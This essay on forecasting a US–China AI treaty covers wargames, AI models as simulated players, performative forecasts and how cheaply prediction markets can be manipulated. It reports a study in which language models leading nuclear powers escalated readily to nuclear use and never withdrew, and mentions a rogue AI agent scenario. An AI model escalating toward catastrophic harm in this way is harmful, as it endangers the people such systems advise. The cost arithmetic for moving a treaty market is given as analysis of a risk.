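In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Schelling ran games at Camp David for officials and outside experts. He and his colleagues found it surprisingly hard to get a war started because players kept looking for ways to avoid one. In late October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin and withdrew without firing. Pauly later studied declassified American games from 1958 to 1972 and found that players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Real leaders also held back, although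 they may have done so for reasons that did not affect the players.

A game on Vietnam called Sigma II-64 looks even more prescient. In September 1964, senior officials including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, simulated bombing North Vietnam. In the game, the bombing failed to break Hanoi's will and the United States was drawn into a ground war. Six months later, the Johnson administration began a sustained bombing campaign and sent in combat troops, with similar results.

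This is some evidence that a game can anticipate how an opponent will respond. But the American military ran many games in those years, and people remember the ones that came true, so we can't infer from Sigma II-64 how often games are right. Sigma II-64 also shows how little effect a game can have on its players, since several of them helped carry out the policy that had failed in the game.

RAND's rogue-agent scenario allows a similar small comparison. Players in 2025 thought that a rogue AI agent would require rapid cooperation with China. After the much milder attack on Hugging Face in 2026, the closest the two governments came to such cooperation was a promise, two months later, of an incident channel.

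The players saw that they needed a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, and negotiators now face the same problem. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides the incidents the channel might cover into the same two groups. Games seem better at finding such problems in advance than at predicting how fast governments will solve them.

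### Language models as players

Human experts are expensive and hard to schedule, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a nuclear superpower in simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, after assessing their own position and their opponent's intentions. The models escalated readily to nuclear use, and none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

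That contrasts sharply with the reluctance of the human players in the Cold War games, but the scenarios and rules differed, and no people played this one. The sample is also smaller than 21 games suggests, because only three models took part. More games with the same model would measure its behavior more precisely, but they wouldn't show how another model, let alone a cabinet, would behave.

An earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), did put people and language models through the same crisis, a fictional confrontation between the United States and China. In it, 214 national security experts played in teams, and the models simulated the teams' discussions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the result. Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones may respond better to such instructions, but anyone who wants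 to simulate a change of government would need to check.

Models may be more useful as advisers or opponents. In a Taiwan crisis game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI council proposed responses that the human council had missed. The humans said afterwards that they would have considered these suggestions and often adopted them, although the AI was sometimes unreliable. The institute, at George Mason University, has since tested AI as the adversary in a NATO game set in the Arctic. Its *Playing the Adversary* (2026) argues that human experts who play the enemy are hard to find and bring their own biases.

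Organisers who lack Chinese players can use an AI opponent. The House exercise used an AI agent whose designers had given it knowledge of both countries' policies and decision-making. But a model's portrayal of Beijing depends on its training data and its designers' instructions, which may contain the same mistakes that American experts make. Before trusting such an agent to negotiate a treaty, organisers could test how well it predicts Chinese decisions made after its training ended, such as votes at the UN.

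### Repeating one scenario every year

A single game is a poor indicator because nobody knows what result to expect. If organisers repeated one scenario every year with similar players, changes in the results could show whether people close to government were becoming more willing to accept verification.

RAND already has the capacity to run many games. Girven, a member of its team, reported in 2025 that RAND had run 52 in about a year, with players spending a combined total of more than 1,400 hours in them. The games covered nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six games each. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible when the aim is to collect ideas, but it makes the runs harder to compare.

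For an annual indicator, the organisers would need to keep these features fixed:

- The crisis and the briefings stay the same. The political background can move with the real world, since changes in real politics are part of what the indicator should detect.
- Each year's players have the same mix of party, seniority and technical knowledge. None has played before, because a returning player already knows the ending.
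- American and Chinese teams negotiate with each other, and the Chinese team includes people who have worked in China's government or its official institutes. If organisers can't recruit them, they should report the result as a measure of American opinion only.
- The staff options do not mention verification, so any proposal comes from the players.
- The umpire follows written rulings for the most likely moves, including an offer of inspections.
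- Two people who do not know which year a transcript comes from decide whether it contains a verification proposal.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in RAND's game about AI and biological weapons asked for better monitoring of proliferation and early warning systems. A government can build both without anyone else's consent, so a team should count as proposing an agreement only if it offers to let outsiders check its own country's AI work in return for similar access to the other country's.

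Suppose 20% of games include such a proposal in the first year and 40% in the second. With *n* games each year, the standard error of the change is:

*√(0.2 × 0.8/n + 0.4 × 0.6/n)*

With 52 games a year, the standard error of the increase is about 9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 37 points. The players' attitudes have probably changed, but by an uncertain amount. With only six games a year, the same increase would amount to about one extra game with a proposal, which could easily happen by chance.

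Even a clear increase should move a forecast only modestly, because players risk nothing by proposing inspections. Suppose a forecaster thinks a rise of this size has a 30% chance of appearing if a binding agreement is coming and a 15% chance if none is (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 2, so seeing the rise would lift her estimate of the chance of an agreement from 15% to 26%. Not seeing it would lower her estimate to 13%.

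Organisers could make the indicator more informative by adding an experiment. In half the games, chosen at random, they would tell the American team in a confidential briefing that its companies are two years ahead of China's. In the other half, they would say the lead is two months. Comparing the two sets of games would provide evidence on whether a close race makes rivals more willing to accept limits, which advocates and sceptics of treaties disagree about.

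## When publishing a forecast changes the chance of a treaty

A treaty forecast can reach diplomats, donors and companies whose decisions affect the outcome. A forecast is *performative* if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts. It is *self-fulfilling* if publishing a higher probability makes the event more likely, and *self-defeating* if doing so makes the event less likely.

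The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, and the bank fails because they withdraw their money. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that forecasts of an epidemic can be self-defeating, because officials who believe them act to slow the disease, and the forecasts then look wrong.

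### The forecast that stays correct

Suppose that publishing a probability *p* changes the true chance of a treaty to:

*a + bp*

Here *a* is the chance if forecasters publish 0%, and *b* measures how strongly readers react to a higher figure. The forecast is still correct after publication only if *p* equals *a + bp*, which gives:

*p = a / (1 − b)*

Suppose *a* is 0.06, and take two invented values of *b*. If higher odds encourage negotiators and *b* is 0.4, the only forecast that stays correct after publication is 0.06 / 0.6, or 10%. If higher odds make campaigners relax and *b* is −0.4, the only such forecast is 0.06 / 1.4, or about 4%. A forecaster who ignored how readers react and published 6% would be wrong in both cases, because the true chance would become 8.4% in the first and 3.6% in the second.

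A forecaster who cares only about her score may prefer a false forecast. When *b* is 0.4, publishing the correct 10% gives her an expected Brier score of 0.09. If she publishes 0%, the true chance falls to 6% and her expected score improves to 0.06. When *b* is −0.4, she does best by publishing about 14%, which cuts the true chance to roughly 0.2%. In both cases she gains by making a treaty less likely, because that makes the outcome more predictable. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses this flaw in scoring rules that otherwise reward honesty.

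### No correct forecast, or several

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react, provided the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. For a probability, a graph of the true chance against the published one shows why. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

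Finding that point is much harder. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster would have to know how people will react, including how much they will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in some otherwise well-behaved economies a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

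There can also be no correct forecast to publish if readers' behaviour changes abruptly at a particular figure. Suppose campaigners work hard if the published chance of a treaty is below 10%, which makes the true chance 15%. If the published chance is 10% or higher, they relax, and the true chance is 5%. Any forecast below 10% is then too low, and any forecast of 10% or more is too high.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) deals with such jumps by letting the forecaster choose between forecasts at random. In the example, she could publish 9.9% half the time and 10% the other half. Her forecasts and the true chance would then both average about 10%. But the method learns from many forecasts and their outcomes, and there will be few AI treaties.

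There can also be several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". Governments that would join a treaty only if they expected others to join are trackers. Suppose they stay away when the published forecast is below 30%, which makes the true chance of a treaty 5%, and negotiate seriously when the forecast is 30% or more, which makes the true chance 60%. Forecasts of 5% and 60% would then both be correct. A widely trusted forecaster would largely decide whether there was a treaty by choosing between them. The forecaster could expect a better Brier score from publishing 5%, because the outcome would then be easier to predict.

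### How readers might react to treaty odds

Publishing low odds might discourage people whose work a treaty depends on. A foundation that sees a 5% forecast may fund something else, and a foreign ministry may assign its best negotiators to other work. This is conjecture, and some people carry on despite low odds. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed a deal between the major powers that included a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was worth recommending even if the audience probably would not listen.

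High odds might make campaigners relax, and there is some evidence of a similar effect in elections. In experiments, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them, and reduced turnout. In survey data from the 2016 US presidential election, they also found that people who expected a decisive result were less likely to report voting, though that correlation could have other causes.

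A field experiment suggests otherwise. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) showed voters different polls before the 2010 elections for US state governors. The polls changed voters' beliefs about how close the race was, but not whether they voted. Neither result applies directly to treaties. One voter almost never decides an election, whereas one senior diplomat or large donor might make a real difference to a negotiation, and diplomats attend negotiations as part of their job.

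A forecast that gives a treaty high odds could also lead AI companies to rush to train models before it takes effect. MIRI's draft agreement would let developers keep running the models they already have, so a company that expected such a treaty in 2028 would have a reason to finish its largest training run in 2027. Governments behaved like this before the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958. In the seven weeks before it began, the United States carried out 37 nuclear tests and safety experiments in Nevada. But the United States was responding to an announced date, and it is conjecture that a forecast alone would have the same effect on AI companies. The effect on the treaty is also uncertain, since a rush might frighten governments into signing sooner or convince them that they were too late.

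### AI 2027 and the argument for racing

A forecast of a race may persuade people to race, even if it gives no odds for a treaty. The best case to examine is the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a race between the United States and China ends in disaster unless the leading developer slows down. *AI 2027* denies trying to bring about what it describes, in a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

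In the interview *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote that scenario, worried that AI companies would cite *AI 2027* to raise money and to excuse cutting corners on safety. He doubted this made much difference, because the companies would otherwise find another justification for what they already wanted to do.

Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When an interviewer asked whether the United States might pause, he said that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His answer can be read as hopeful or discouraging, since he did not reject a pause outright but thought first of competition with China.

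Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, goes much further in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, claiming that the United States built its "entire national policy" on the idea behind such forecasts. He reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry when Kokotajlo moved his predicted dates back. That suggests some officials were paying attention, but it does not show that the scenario changed a decision. American officials had talked for years about beating China in technology before *AI 2027* appeared. By late 2026 the same administration had rejected a slowdown and opened talks with Beijing, so a reader could credit the scenario with either.

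Readers may also react to a forecast that the forecaster never made. Kokotajlo calls the probability of the exact events in *AI 2027* "extremely small", yet some readers took the story as a confident prediction. The relevant *p* in the formula is therefore the probability that readers think was forecast.

### What it would cost to move a market

Someone can also change a published probability on purpose. Manifold's automated market maker holds a reserve of "yes" and "no" shares and sets the price by their ratio. In the simplest version of its rule, someone who wants to raise the price has to spend:

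*number of "no" shares in reserve × (√(new odds / old odds) − 1)*

Suppose a small market on an AI treaty has 100 "no" shares and 900 "yes" shares in reserve, which makes the price of "yes" 10%, and each winning share pays a dollar. A manipulator could raise the price to 15% by spending about $26, which would buy her about 212 "yes" shares. If the true chance is 10%, those shares are worth about $21 on average, so her expected loss is only about $5.

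Real markets have been almost as cheap to move. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to have their prices pushed up by 5 percentage points, pushed down by 5 points or left alone. They skipped any market where the bet would have cost more than about $2. In a follow-up with real money on 110 markets, moving a price by 4 points cost $15.72 on average and $175 at most.

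Other traders only partly reversed the changes. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down was 10 points at first, about 7.5 after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. In an earlier experiment at racetracks, the effect of random bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their own changes lasted partly because they were small enough to look plausible.

Treaty markets may be easier to manipulate than those in the main experiment, which left out questions that would resolve after 2025. Rasooly and Rozzi think that markets due to resolve in, say, 2030 may be relatively easy to manipulate. Other forecasts of the same event may offer some protection. In markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, 47% of the price change made in the experiment disappeared within a week, against 23% elsewhere, although the difference could be chance. But only 22 people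 contributed to the Metaculus forecast for a US–China treaty, so a few coordinated accounts might move that as well.

Several groups could gain from manipulating treaty odds. A developer that opposed limits might want a treaty to look hopeless, a campaign group might want it to look close, and a government might want credit for stalled talks. The Atlantic Council's *Weaponizing the odds* describes how a foreign government could use one six-figure trade to move a thin market on whether a regime will survive, then have friendly media cite the price as neutral evidence. This scenario is hypothetical. Manipulators would also have to guess how readers will react to treaty odds. A low price might discourage diplomats, as an opponent of the treaty would hope, or it might alarm campaigners into working harder.

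A failed attempt to manipulate a prediction market can still do damage by making people distrust the market. In the experiment reported in *Manipulation and mistrust in prediction markets* (2022), managers who suspected manipulation trusted the market less and made worse decisions, even when nobody was manipulating it.

Traders can also try to change the event or how it is reported. *Why Prediction Markets Need Trust and Safety Professionals* (Ferentinos, Borsky and Guillory, 2026) describes a reporter who received threats and offers of money over a story on a missile strike that would decide a large market. Polymarket's question on a US–China AI channel relied partly on "credible reporting", so it was open to similar pressure on reporters. Questions about pauses also tempt insiders at AI companies to profit from what they know or control. OpenAI dismissed an employee over alleged bets based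 on confidential information, and under Kalshi's broad terms a manager might be able to trigger a payout by pausing one minor model.

### Publishing, delaying or keeping forecasts private

Forecasters could publish conditional forecasts instead of a single figure. A forecast of "30% if both governments start formal talks by June, 3% if they don't" is less discouraging to a diplomat than "5%", because it suggests that starting talks matters. But the gap between the two figures may exaggerate the effect of talks, since governments that start them may already be more willing to sign.

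Forecasters could, with little effort, state how they assume people will respond to a forecast. In the example with *b* at 0.4, a forecaster could write that her estimate is 10% if negotiators are encouraged by it and lower if they ignore it. Readers who expect a different reaction could then adjust the figure. She would often be guessing, but publishing the number alone also involves a guess, usually that nobody will react.

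A forecaster who waits until after a summit to publish cannot influence the summit, and outsiders can still score her forecast if she first gives a dated copy to someone they trust. But the delay makes the forecast useless to anyone who has to prepare for the summit. Removing a forecast without keeping a record is worse. According to Moynihan's *The (Poly)Market Nobody Knows How to Govern*, Polymarket took down a market on a nuclear detonation, leaving no public trace of it, after people had bet nearly $1 million.

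Private forecasts for officials do not avoid the problem, because officials are the readers most able to change the outcome. A secret memo that gives a treaty a 3% chance could do more to end the talks than the same figure on a public website, and outsiders could not challenge it. Secrecy also creates a temptation to mislead. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters who knew exactly how far the public believed them could publish a false forecast and give a correct one in private.

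The main objection to this caution is that silence does more harm than distortion. Kokotajlo compares silence to keeping quiet on a bus heading for a cliff in case the driver accelerates. The argument is persuasive for warnings about AI, since people can't respond to a danger they haven't heard of, but less so for a treaty probability based on a handful of answers, which isn't a warning. Publishing is still the better default, because outsiders can check a public forecast, and nobody knows whether the distortion is large or in which direction it goes. Forecasters should publish the number of participants and the assumed response alongside the figure, and delay release only when a specific decision is days away.

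### Does anyone read treaty forecasts?

Prediction markets now have a large audience. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Betting on war?* (2026), CNN agreed in December 2025 to show a news ticker based on Kalshi's prices, and Dow Jones, publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, made Polymarket its official partner in January 2026. It is unclear whether any official working on the US–China AI dialogue looks at these odds.

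Forecasts of AI treaties have probably had far too few readers to affect the chance of a treaty. If *b* is 0.01 rather than 0.4, the forecast that stays correct after publication is 6.06% rather than 10%. That is only 0.06 percentage points above *a*, much less than the uncertainty in *a* itself. *AI 2027* reached many more influential readers, but it gave them a story about a race, not a probability of an agreement. Forecasters can therefore ignore the effect of publication for now. They should reconsider if a negotiator cites treaty odds in public or a news channel starts to display them. Both are most likely when a deal seems close, and a small bet in a thinly traded market could then make headlines.
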